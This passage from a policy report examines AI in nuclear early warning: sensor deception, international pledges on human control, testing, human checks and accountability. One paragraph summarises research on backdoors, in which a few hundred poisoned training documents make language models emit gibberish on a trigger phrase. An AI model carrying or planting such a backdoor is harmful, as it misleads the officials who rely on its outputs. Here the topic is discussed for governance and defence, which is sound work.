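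Deceiving sensors has a stronger record of changing decisions. In 2022 Ukrainian forces built wooden copies of American rocket launchers that looked real through Russian drone cameras. Ukrainian officials told the Washington Post that Russia had fired at least ten cruise missiles at the copies. The figure comes from the side that gained from the deception, but the method is ancient and it plausibly worked.

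False position data can create an apparent threat as well as a false target. In June 2021 the public ship-tracking system showed a British and a Dutch warship sailing close to the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, while live webcams showed both ships in port in Odesa. Nobody has established publicly who falsified the tracks. Software that relied on the tracking system alone would have reported a provocation that did not happen, but comparing the tracks with the webcam footage immediately showed that they were false.

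Attacks on the AI models themselves remain mostly laboratory demonstrations. In 2017 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made a plastic turtle that an image classifier labelled as a rifle from most angles. In October 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that 250 poisoned documents in the training data could make LLMs of several sizes produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. The number of documents needed hardly grew with model size, so a large body of clean training data may offer little protection.

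The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* warns that poisoned data or manipulated inputs could distort early-warning analysis, but cites no case of this happening. An attacker would have to get false material into a secret military training set, or learn enough about the model to design an input that fools it. Both are harder than fooling a public model. A model that summarises news reports and social media during a crisis is more exposed, because anyone can publish the text it reads.

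## Principles that states have adopted or proposed

No treaty limits the use of AI in military warning or crisis assessment. States have instead agreed on voluntary principles, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have declared that people will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Faulty sensors, outdated databases and forged videos do their harm before a decision is made, by misleading the people who make it. The value of the principles therefore depends largely on whether they also cover the information those people rely on.

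### The main texts

The US defense department adopted five ethical principles in February 2020: its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. NATO followed in October 2021 with six: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. In 2023 the US government launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which took similar ideas to states outside the alliance. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started, have produced three texts. The UN General Assembly has passed resolutions on military AI in general and one on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

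| Text | Date | Supporters | Major powers absent or opposed | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US defense department's five principles | February 2020 | The department | Not applicable | Internal policy |
| NATO's six principles | October 2021 | NATO's members, now 32 | Non-members such as China and Russia | Political commitment |
| Political Declaration | 2023 | Nearly 60 states by late 2024 | China, Russia, India | Political commitment |
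| REAIM Call to Action, The Hague | February 2023 | More than 50 states | Russia, India (accounts conflict on China) | Political commitment |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul | September 2024 | More than 60 states | China, Russia, India | Political commitment |
| REAIM Pathways to Action, A Coruña | February 2026 | 45 states by July 2026 | United States, China, Russia, India | Political commitment |
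| UN resolution 79/239 on military AI | December 2024 | 165 votes in committee | Russia voted against | Recommendation |
| UN resolution 80/58 on military AI | December 2025 | 167 votes | United States and Russia voted against | Recommendation |
| UN resolution 80/23 on AI in NC3 | December 2025 | 118 votes | United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against; China and India abstained | Recommendation |

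Support for the REAIM texts has fallen. According to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, only 35 of the 85 countries at the A Coruña summit signed the declaration there. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, counted 40 soon afterwards, compared with more than 60 for the Seoul text. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later listed 45, of which three (Britain, France and Pakistan) have nuclear weapons. Press reports in 2023 named China among the supporters of the first text, but SIPRI (2026) writes that China has not endorsed the REAIM declarations.

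The Pentagon does not appear to have withdrawn its five principles, but they probably have less influence than they did. In an AI strategy issued in January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed "utopian idealism" about responsible AI and told officials to obtain models free of supplier restrictions on lawful military use.

### Which duties reach warning and assessment

The next table compares what each text asks of states.

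| Text | Reliability | Training | Accountability | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US defense department | Well-defined uses, tested throughout a system's life | Staff should understand the technology | People remain responsible | No specific duty; staff must be able to switch off a misbehaving system |
| NATO | The same, with NATO or national certification | No specific duty | Clear human responsibility | As above |
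| Political Declaration | The same, with monitoring of systems that keep learning | Users and approvers should know a system's limits and guard against automation bias | Senior officials oversee high-consequence uses; methods can be audited | As above |
| REAIM 2023 | Names unreliability as a concern | Personnel should understand the systems | People remain responsible for decisions | Names unintended escalation as a concern |
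| REAIM 2024 | Safeguards against malfunction and bias | Personnel should be able to understand, explain and trace outputs | Responsibility can never pass to machines | Names miscalculation and escalation as risks; encourages confidence-building measures |
| REAIM 2026 | Risk assessments and robust testing | Training and education for operators | Human responsibility for AI-powered weapons; clear chains of command | None in Dawn's summary |
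| UN, military AI | No specific duty | Voluntary sharing of knowledge with developing countries | No specific duty | Names miscalculation and escalation as risks; arranges talks |
| UN, AI in NC3 | Names hallucinations and misleading outputs as concerns | No specific duty | Nuclear-armed states should publish their policies | Human control and oversight of NC3 |

Most of these duties apply to warning software, at least as written. The Political Declaration covers decision-support systems as well as weapons, and the Pentagon's principles cover both combat and non-combat uses. The Blueprint for Action (REAIM, 2024) lists decision-support systems for combat operations among the uses that deserve particular attention. A missile-track filter or an LLM that summarises intelligence could fall under any of these. By contrast, the A Coruña text's clause on human responsibility, as Dawn describes it,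 concerns AI-powered weapons.

The reliability duty is much easier to meet for some systems than for others. The track filter for American infrared satellites has one well-defined use, and engineers can test it on past tracks. A model that estimates how China would respond to the loss of a naval base also has a defined use, but nobody has a set of past cases to test it on. Taken literally, the duty to test would keep such a model out of crisis assessment, but in practice each government decides what counts as enough testing.

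None of the texts sets a maximum rate of false alarms or missed warnings, or requires well-calibrated probabilities or a check for whether different systems make the same errors. A state that tested its satellite and radar software separately, and found that each rarely raised a false alarm, could reasonably claim to have met every reliability clause in the table. But it would not know whether the two programs tend to raise false alarms together, in which case an alarm from both would be weak evidence of an attack.

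The Political Declaration sets out the most specific duty on training, and the experiments on people support it, since participants who had seen an AI fail were less likely to follow its bad advice. But the declaration mentions only automation bias. Officers trained only to distrust AI output might disregard correct data, as the crew of the USS Vincennes did.

The duties on escalation are the weakest. Being able to switch off a system helps when a drone flies off course. Officers can also disconnect a warning program that has raised a false alarm, but by then their superiors may have read the warning and a rival may have seen bombers take off.

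### Seven national pledges

Human control is the commitment that people, not machines, decide on the use of nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, all five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) have stated this commitment in some form, and India and Pakistan have issued similar statements. Most of the wording below comes from *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, a speech by the association's director (Kimball, 2026).

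| State | Form | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Nuclear Posture Review, 2022; NPT report, 2026 | A human "in the loop" for "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
| Britain and France | Joint paper with the United States, 2022 | "All actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use |
| China | Statement with the United States, November 2024 | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" |
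| Russia | NPT report, May 2026 | Human judgement has "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" |
| India | UN statement, October 2026 | "The decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans" |
| Pakistan | National statement | Similar, according to the Arms Control Association |

India's wording comes from *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (News India Times, 2026), which reports a speech by the member of parliament Manish Tewari. According to *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI* (Ballawar, 2026), India had made a related statement to the Conference on Disarmament in February.

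Israel and North Korea are the exceptions. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons. A 2022 North Korean law provides for an "automatic" nuclear strike if an attack endangers the country's command system, though "automatic" does not necessarily mean that a machine would launch it.

The pledges differ mainly in whether they include the word "informing", which appears in the American, British and French versions. A missile warning informs a president's decision, so those versions also cover early warning. The Chinese and Indian wording covers only the decision itself. Russia's wording is so broad that it could cover everything or very little.

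Kimball reports that the first 2023 version of the Political Declaration included the wider wording, in a clause on human control over actions "informing and executing" nuclear decisions, and that the version now published has no such clause. The Declaration therefore applies to warning software in general but contains no rule specific to nuclear weapons.

The second Trump administration has kept the American pledge, repeating it in the 2026 US report to the NPT conference. But it did not endorse the A Coruña text, and it voted against both UN resolutions of 2025. In 2024, Congress made it US policy that AI must not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decisions. That law covers how people execute an order but doesn't cover the information that led to it.

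### How the United States and China reached the same sentence

Two former American officials, Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, recalled the origins of the pledge in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body created by Congress, recommended that states affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. McGuire, who had worked for the commission, proposed such a pledge when he moved to the White House that year. Defence officials found the idea "weird". He thinks the pledge got into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review partly because those officials had more important arguments to win. Britain and France made their version of the pledge later that year.

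American diplomats then tried for about two years to get a similar statement from China. In May 2024 the State Department official Paul Dean publicly invited China and Russia to match the Western pledge, according to GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot*. In September China declined to support the REAIM Blueprint, and Just Security reports that China objected mainly to the clause on human involvement in nuclear decisions. On 16 November, after Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima, both governments reported that the leaders had affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

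China may have accepted the joint sentence in November, after refusing the Blueprint in September, because the sentence was narrower. The Blueprint covered "all actions critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions, while the joint sentence covered only the decision and so committed China to nothing on early warning. China might also have preferred a statement with the United States alone to a text that other states had drafted. Neither government has explained the difference.

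Vaddi would not call the result an agreement, but he considered getting "the same sentence on two readouts of a meeting" an achievement. On the American side, leaving early warning open was deliberate, at least for McGuire. He called "no AI in NC3" a "profoundly wrong" slogan and expects AI to be "hugely beneficial" for detecting attacks.

### Why the nuclear powers voted against human control

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted for the first time on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). In resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the Assembly "demands" human control and oversight of NC3 systems, including those that contain AI. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that such systems will not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves, and to tell "relevant forums" how they put this into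 practice. The Assembly has no power to bind states on such a matter, despite the word "demands".

This text covers early warning more clearly than most of the national pledges, because NC3 includes the sensors and staff that warn of an attack. Its preamble also comes closest of any of the texts to addressing crisis assessment. It says that AI could produce "flawed, inaccurate or misleading outputs and understandings", but it creates no duty to prevent them.

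None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) describes a divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states. That divide is real but incomplete, because 41 of the 44 abstaining states have no nuclear weapons. Some of them may have abstained because they rely on an ally's nuclear forces.

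Britain and France opposed the resolution even though its preamble takes note of their own pledge. They may have objected to its call to publish policies and report on them, or to its opening line, which describes the elimination of nuclear weapons as the only absolute guarantee against their use. They probably did not object to human control itself, because their pledge already covers "all actions critical to informing" a nuclear decision.

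The United States has been more open about its objection to the broader resolution, 80/58, which urges states to address the opportunities and risks of military AI and arranged talks in Geneva. It supported a similar text in 2024, which only Russia and North Korea opposed in committee, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the US delegation's 2025 warning of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". Resolution 80/58 created no such regime, so the US must have been objecting to where the talks might lead.

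The United States stayed away from the Geneva talks in June 2026. Participants considered measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to voluntary information exchanges but reached no consensus, according to Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*. Russia's representative was "adamantly opposed" to any binding measure. Russia has long argued that the subject belongs with the existing Geneva negotiations on autonomous weapons, where decisions require consensus, so any state can block them.

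In November 2026 the 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to work towards an accord on autonomous weapons by 2028, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed a commitment to make it legally binding. Support for action is much broader in the General Assembly, where 163 states backed a resolution on such weapons, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. Even a binding accord would probably not cover early warning, since a program that reports an incoming attack does not select or strike a target.

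### The 2026 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

At the NPT conference in spring 2026, the nuclear powers had another chance to endorse human control. Sethi and Samudra (2026) report that proposals for it at first had "unusually broad support". Elbahtimy writes in *One Day To Go* that the second revised draft of the final document called for the "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control". In the third revision, the drafters replaced this with a reference to discussing the "risks and benefits" of emerging technologies.

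InDepthNews (2026) reports that only Russia had opposed the AI language in earlier drafts. This is one outlet's account, and it is hard to reconcile with Russia's report to the same conference, which called the decisive role of human judgement "an immutable constant". Perhaps Russia was willing to describe its own practice but not to accept a common standard that others could hold it to. Britain and France may have had similar reservations about the General Assembly's resolution.

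The AI clause would have failed in any case. The conference ended without an agreed document for the third consecutive time, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) attributes the lack of agreement largely to a sentence on Iran's nuclear programme that the United States insisted on and Iran refused.

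### A human decision based on a wrong assessment

Critics of the pledges point out that a person can keep full control of a decision and still make it on false information. Suppose a model's estimate of the chance that a rival will attack is far too high. A satellite then raises a false alarm, and officers who accept the estimate tell the president that the warning is probably real. The president considers the options for as long as time allows and orders a launch. The order is consistent with the US-China statement because a person made the decision.

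Evidence from outside nuclear command supports the objection. In Tao's simulation, every participant who launched on the trusted AI's bad advice made the decision themselves. Pentagon policy required people to select every target in Iran, but American forces hit a school that an old record listed as a military site.

The wider American, British and French wording partly addresses the objection, because it puts people in the process that informs the president. Its effect depends on what those people do. A person controls what is reported to superiors if the satellite filter only marks doubtful tracks, but if the filter withholds them, people approve every report without ever seeing what was left out. Withholding tracks arguably breaks the spirit of the pledge, though a government could claim that it complies with the wording.

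SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) finds that states broadly agree on retaining human control in nuclear decisions but differ on how to approach it. According to SIPRI's 2026 study, the United States uses the term "human control" for nuclear decisions and "human judgement" for the use of conventional force. This distinction is hard to maintain in early warning because the same American satellites serve both regional commanders and the president, and a crisis assessment that begins with conventional forces can become part of a nuclear briefing.

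In March 2026 Admiral Richard Correll, who commands American nuclear forces, told Congress that AI was "now integral" to his command's mission because it helped to analyse "vast data streams". He did not say whether this included early warning.

It is also unclear whether human control continues once a nuclear war has begun. McGuire insists that a person must make the first decision but expects officials to delegate many later ones, some perhaps to AI. Vaddi imagines a president approving one general option, after which autonomous weapons find their own targets. Such delegation is hard to reconcile with the American pledge, which applies "in all cases" and covers ending nuclear use as well as starting it.

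### Making the pledges operational

Defenders of the pledges reply that a common principle is a first step, and that states can add detail later. A state that keeps even the narrow version will not build a system like the Soviet Perimeter without the officer in the bunker. The pledge may also reassure a rival. In Schwartz and Horowitz's first British survey, people thought nuclear use was more likely when a computer would make the final decision. But a rival cannot check whether the state is keeping the pledge, and may not believe it in a crisis.

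The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* calls the US-China statement "an encouraging precedent" but says it did not define how the commitment should work in practice. It proposes a minimum standard under which decision-makers know when AI has produced an assessment, can challenge its assumptions and confidence levels, and have the authority and time to disregard it.

This standard answers the objection much more directly than the pledges do. A president who knew that the officers' confidence rested on an untested model could ask how likely an attack would be if the model were wrong. The hardest condition to satisfy is giving the president enough time. If Bruce Blair was right that a president might have about one minute to choose, there would be little time to question a model. Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to give up plans for prompt retaliation, which would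 help more than any change to the software. Those states have strong reasons to resist, because a state that waits may lose some of its forces.

Kimball also proposes keeping early-warning AI physically disconnected from launch authority and banning AI from selecting nuclear targets. Disconnection would prevent a false alarm from directly triggering a launch, but a president who believed the alarm could still order one.

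Neither proposal yet has common definitions or accountability mechanisms, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, and the nuclear powers have not held sustained talks on how to put the principle into practice. Kimball suggests that they regularly report the AI they use in nuclear command, and the safeguards they apply, to a standing group of government experts. Resolution 80/23, which none of them voted for, already urges them to take a weaker version of that step.

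A more precise commitment would at least make a breach recognisable. Only a launch that no person decided on would clearly violate the November 2024 commitment. States could also promise never to treat an AI assessment as confirmation of a warning unless the assessment drew on independent evidence. An inspector general or a parliamentary committee with access to secret records could then check whether officers had followed the rule.

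## Testing, human checks and accountability within a state

Governments that pledge human control still decide for themselves how to test their warning software, who checks its output and who is accountable for mistakes. Analysts have proposed many safeguards, most borrowed from aviation, nuclear power and intelligence work. Some apply years before an alert and others only after it. Nearly all of them take time, cost money or cause officers to miss some real attacks.

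### Before the software enters service

The first safeguard is to limit what AI may be used for. An agency might let AI filter satellite tracks but forbid its use to estimate whether a rival intends to attack. Such limits keep AI out of judgements that nobody can test, and LLMs have proved inconsistent in simulated crises. The drawback is that analysts cannot use a banned model to find patterns they have overlooked. A milder rule would let them use the model to find documents and suggest questions, but not to give a probability of attack.

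Tests should look for failures that ordinary use rarely reveals. *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes measuring how often a model invents facts when working with realistic, possibly secret data. Testers would also observe operators using the system while tired, distracted or under pressure, and stage attacks on it using known methods.

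Repeated runs matter because an LLM may answer sensibly 99 times and raise a baseless alarm the next time. At that rate, testers who run a scenario five times have only about a 5 per cent chance of seeing a baseless alarm. They would need about 300 runs for a 95 per cent chance. They can easily run software alone that many times, but they cannot repeat a test with a tired crew over 300 night shifts, so tests of people and software together will always rely on a small number of runs.

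Testing does not reduce the time available during an alert, but it does delay improvements to the software. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 stated that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). That may be true of office software, but it is less convincing for a missile-warning system that already works, because a few months' delay would do little harm and a new fault could be very dangerous.

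Officials also have to decide what counts as passing a test. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) draw on a standard from nuclear power. In 1986, American regulators set a benchmark that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once per million years of reactor operation. Saltini and Pan suggest that states could keep the risk of an accidental nuclear launch below 1 in 10 million a year. To estimate that risk, analysts would draw an event tree, a diagram that starts with an error and gives the probability that each safeguard fails to stop it.

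Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model reports ten non-existent threats a year. Other systems fail to correct 1 in 100 of them, officers miss 1 in 100 of the errors that remain, and leaders launch on 1 in 1,000 of those that reach them. The risk of a mistaken launch is then 1 in a million a year, ten times the proposed limit. If the officers rely on the same faulty data as the other systems, they might miss half of the remaining errors, which would raise the risk to 1 in 20,000 a year, 500 times the limit.

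Confirming from experience that a state had met the limit would take about 30 million years without an accidental launch, so the result depends on estimates. Saltini and Pan accept that the method does not account well for human and organisational failures. They add that states may find they cannot calculate the risk with confidence, which would itself show how little a promise of human control guarantees. An event tree is probably more useful for comparing two designs than for proving that either is safe.

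### While officers are handling an alert

There is good evidence that independent sources protect against shared error. Checks with other sensors exposed the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980. Higgins also recommends using several models trained on different data and making sure the warning system still works with the AI switched off.

A second source takes time to consult, and it can miss an attack that the first one detected. If two sensors each detect 99 per cent of attacks and their misses are independent, requiring both to agree roughly doubles the share of missed attacks, from 1 to 2 per cent. A sensible compromise is to allow minor precautions based on one source and require two for anything a rival could mistake for an attack.

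Crews also need to retain the skills to work without the AI. A bill approved by the Senate Armed Services Committee would order the Pentagon to study how AI affects "essential warfighter skills" (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

The next safeguard is to display uncertainty and dissent, so that leaders do not assume a clear presentation is a reliable one. Kimball quotes Shanahan's warning that combining many data sources with AI "may create false confidence". A better display would show the stated probability, how much it varied across repeated runs, the sources behind it and which analysts disagreed. Experiments support expressing the probability in numbers as well as words.

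The evidence for displaying dissent is weaker. In the American intelligence estimate on Iraq of October 2002, the State Department's analysts disputed the claim that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The secret version recorded their dissent, but the public version left it out, and the United States invaded five months later. A recorded dissent does little good if leaders have already made up their minds. It can also do harm in a real attack if a reluctant leader uses it as a reason to wait.

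Human verification is meant to catch errors that earlier checks missed. It works only if the officer has something to check the AI's output against, knows how to check it and has the authority to reject it. West Point cadets resisted bad advice fairly well when they could see the aircraft, while many of Tao's participants followed an AI they trusted even when the evidence in front of them contradicted it.

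One promising technique is to make people think before they see the machine's answer. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca and two colleagues asked people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. People followed wrong advice less often when they had to wait for the advice, ask for it or first decide for themselves, although they disliked these requirements. A watch officer could record an estimate before opening the AI's assessment, but it is unknown whether this would work in a warning centre.

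Verification takes up scarce decision time when a missile may be in flight, but the delay matters much less in crisis assessment. Verification can also cause missed warnings, since an officer with the power to reject alarms may reject a real one.

### After the alert

Records help investigators to reproduce a failure, which NORAD's staff could not do after the false alarm of November 1979. An LLM's failures are even harder to reproduce because the same question may produce a different answer the next day, and the supplier may have replaced the model by then. A useful log therefore includes the input data, the instructions, the model version and the settings. Software can record most of this automatically, so logging takes no time during an alert. But the log would be valuable to a spy, and officers who expect blame may write their entries to protect themselves.

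Review after an error should stop it from happening again, as with NORAD's changes after June 1980. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes from pilots and air traffic controllers, who are generally protected from punishment for what they disclose. Serious false alarms are much rarer than aviation errors, so reviewers of warning systems would have to learn mainly from alerts that officers dismissed.

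Reviews can also lead to overcorrection. Commanders may demand stronger evidence after a public false alarm and miss the next attack, or accept weaker evidence after a surprise attack and raise a false alarm. Reviewers could reduce this risk by studying a sample of ordinary decisions as well as the failures that made the news.

### Who would carry out the checks

FAS proposes a division of work for the United States. Five bodies would write a common framework for assessing AI in nuclear systems:

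- the Pentagon office responsible for nuclear, chemical and biological defence policy, which oversees nuclear modernisation;
- STRATCOM, which would bring knowledge of operations and escalation risks;
- DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, which has experience of attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses;
- the under secretary of defense for policy, who would check the framework against international commitments;
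- the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the warheads and tests commercial AI models for nuclear risks.

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) and STRATCOM would then apply the framework. Oversight would be strictest for systems whose failure could cause escalation, such as early warning, and lighter for uses such as modelling how warheads age. FAS also wants DARPA and the CDAO to join the Nuclear Weapons Council, the body of senior defence and energy officials that approves military requirements for nuclear weapons. Both could attend one of its subcommittees without a change in the law.

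The plan has two weaknesses. It sets no maximum error rate, so officials could run every test and still disagree about whether a system had passed. It would also have STRATCOM help judge systems that its own staff want to use, alongside an office whose job includes spreading AI through the department. A policy fellow wrote the memo, and there is no sign that the Pentagon has adopted it.

*AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative in September 2026, proposes fail-safe reviews in which outside reviewers play a central role. A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent and regular examination of how to prevent accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Isabelle Williams, a senior director at the organisation, wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out reviews that take account of AI.

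Williams argues that AI undermines assumptions behind earlier safety reviews: that systems behave largely as designed, that people make the important judgements, and that engineers can test the technology adequately. She also wants reviewers to look beyond nuclear command to AI used for intelligence, cyber operations and targeting.

A commission led by the former diplomat Jeane Kirkpatrick carried out a similar review for the US defense department in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another, which included warning systems, in the defense act for 2022. The Pentagon has not published a full account of the later review, so outsiders cannot tell how closely it examined AI. No government is known to have begun the kind of review that Williams proposes.

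The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* describes a project with the Arms Control Association and a Berkeley research group to draw up a list of specific safeguards. The partners plan to test them in tabletop exercises, first for the United States and then with experts on other nuclear-armed states. Shanahan considers exercises crucial but insufficient, because no simulation can reproduce the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis.

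### American law and policy

Current American rules are strictest about carrying out a launch order and much looser about the information that leads to one.

| Rule | Status | Main requirement | Does it cover warning and assessment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence act for 2025, section 1638 | In force | AI should not compromise "positive human actions" in executing the president's nuclear decisions | No |
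| Defence act for 2026, section 1533 | In force; framework due June 2027 | A standard way to assess the Pentagon's AI models | Yes, but guaranteed only for systems with at least 500 users a year |
| Defence act for 2026, section 1513 | In force | Security standards against poisoned data and tampering | Yes |
| Pentagon Directive 3000.09 | In force; update ordered in June 2026 | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force | No, only weapon systems |
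| Presidential memorandum NSPM-11 | In force since June 2026 | Reliable and controllable AI, tested before use | Yes, in general terms |
| Senate committee's defence bill for 2027 | Not passed by mid-November 2026 | No AI decision to launch a nuclear weapon; a database of failures and near misses | The launch ban does not; the database might |

The threshold of 500 users could exclude important systems. Only a few dozen analysts might use a model that estimates a rival's nuclear intentions, and Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems may have few users. Congress also left the Pentagon to set its own performance standards. The department has until January 2028 to finish assessing its major systems, and suppliers will have replaced many of today's models by then.

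NSPM-11, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, changed policy on both intelligence and weapons. It replaced President Biden's memorandum on AI and national security and its accompanying guidance, according to *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026). That guidance, from October 2024, had banned agencies from removing people from actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's nuclear decisions. It had also banned them from issuing intelligence analysis based solely on AI without clearly warning the reader.

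The administration repeated the nuclear commitment to other countries in its 2026 report to the NPT conference, but that report does not instruct US agencies. It is unclear whether later guidance restored the rule on intelligence analysis. If it did not, the United States has dropped the safeguard closest to the disclosure Shanahan wants.

Trump also gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. According to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), the aim is AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". A warning system could meet that standard and still send commanders false reports.

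The Senate committee's bill would go further than current law. According to Liang, weapons covered by it would need a manual override and records of how they chose their targets, and the Pentagon's operational test office would have to check that systems work against an enemy who adapts. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The committee left out a separate proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting.

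The House passed a less detailed version by 216 votes to 212 in July 2026, but the Senate had not taken up its own bill. Committee staff were still negotiating in mid-November, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). If Congress does not pass a final text by 3 January 2027, both bills expire.

### British rules

Britain relies on policy instead of a specific law. The Arms Control Association reports that the government's June 2022 defence AI strategy promised "human political control" of its nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". That promise leaves room for AI in early warning, though Britain's joint pledge with the United States and France later that year also covers actions that inform a decision.

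The UK defence ministry's detailed instructions, issued in November 2024 as *JSP 936*, cover many uses of AI besides weapons. They require risk assessments throughout a system's life and make named senior officers responsible for AI in their part of the ministry, which gives investigators someone to question. But the instructions are internal policy, which ministers can change without a vote in Parliament.

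Britain also has more time for checks than the United States allows itself. It keeps a missile submarine hidden at sea, so a prime minister can wait for an attack to be confirmed and still retaliate. But Britain receives missile-warning data from the United States, and British rules do not bind the American engineers whose software processes that data.

### One alert and its record

An invented example shows what a good record would contain. During a border confrontation, a program reports that a rival's missile brigade has left its base and estimates an 80 per cent chance that it will attack within a day.

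The program started from a 10 per cent chance of an attack, or odds of 1 to 9. A satellite image multiplied the odds by four, and two agent reports each multiplied them by three, giving 36 to 9, or 80 per cent. But the analyst discovers that both reports came from the same agent. Counting them as one report gives 12 to 9, or 57 per cent. The brigade has also held an exercise in the same week for three years, and nothing has moved at its warhead store. The analyst judges that these two facts together divide the odds by four, giving 12 to 36, or 25 per cent.

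| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Data used | Satellite image taken at 01:40; two agent reports |
| Model version | 4.2, installed nine days earlier; testers had approved only 4.1 |
| Stated probability | 80% at 02:10 |
| Contrary evidence | Same agent behind both reports; yearly exercise; no movement at the warhead store |
| Human judgement | Analyst: 25%. A second analyst dissents: 50% |
| Who accepted it | The watch commander, at 02:31, as grounds for a new satellite image but not for dispersing aircraft |
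| Who could stop it | The analyst could hold the alert for 15 minutes; the commander could withhold it; the defence minister could refuse to raise the alert level |
| Outcome | Image at 05:50 shows the brigade at a training ground; no attack follows |

Without this record, a reviewer would know only that the program had estimated an 80 per cent chance of attack and that no attack had come. That would prove little, because one in five such warnings should be false even if the program is well calibrated. The record shows two faults that might otherwise have gone unnoticed: the double-counted agent and the untested version.

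The checks took 21 minutes, which was acceptable for a warning about the next day. Officers facing a missile in flight would have had to act before finishing half of them. In such cases, software would have to record the data and people's actions as they happened, and officers could add their reasons later.

### Who is responsible for what

The developer in this example should have told the government that the program treats every report as independent. The commander who installed version 4.2 before testers approved it is responsible for that decision and for the rules on what actions follow an 80 per cent warning. The analysts are responsible for looking for contrary evidence and reporting their disagreement. The minister is responsible for any rise in the alert level. Political leaders are also responsible for choices they made long before, such as how quickly their forces must be ready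 to respond.

New American policy moves some responsibility from developers to the government. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* reports that, under NSPM-11, contracts must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system. This protects a warning centre from a supplier withdrawing its software in a crisis. But a company that found a dangerous fault would have to persuade officials to install the fix, so officials who delayed would share the blame for any resulting harm.

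West (2024), in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, argues that existing law can hold commanders and states responsible for what AI does in war. She thinks commanders can fairly bear that responsibility if the system behaves predictably and its users are trained and disciplined. Her argument is reasonable for targeting, her main subject. It helps less with early warning, because the law of armed conflict applies only once a conflict has begun. A false warning that leads a state to disperse its bombers in peacetime would probably not violate that law, so accountability would depend on military discipline, contracts and politics.

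When many people share responsibility, the most junior may take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. An analyst who had only two minutes to check the invented alert, and no access to the agents' identities, could hardly be blamed for accepting the 80 per cent figure. Whoever set the deadline and restricted the access would be more at fault.

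### Where secrecy blocks review

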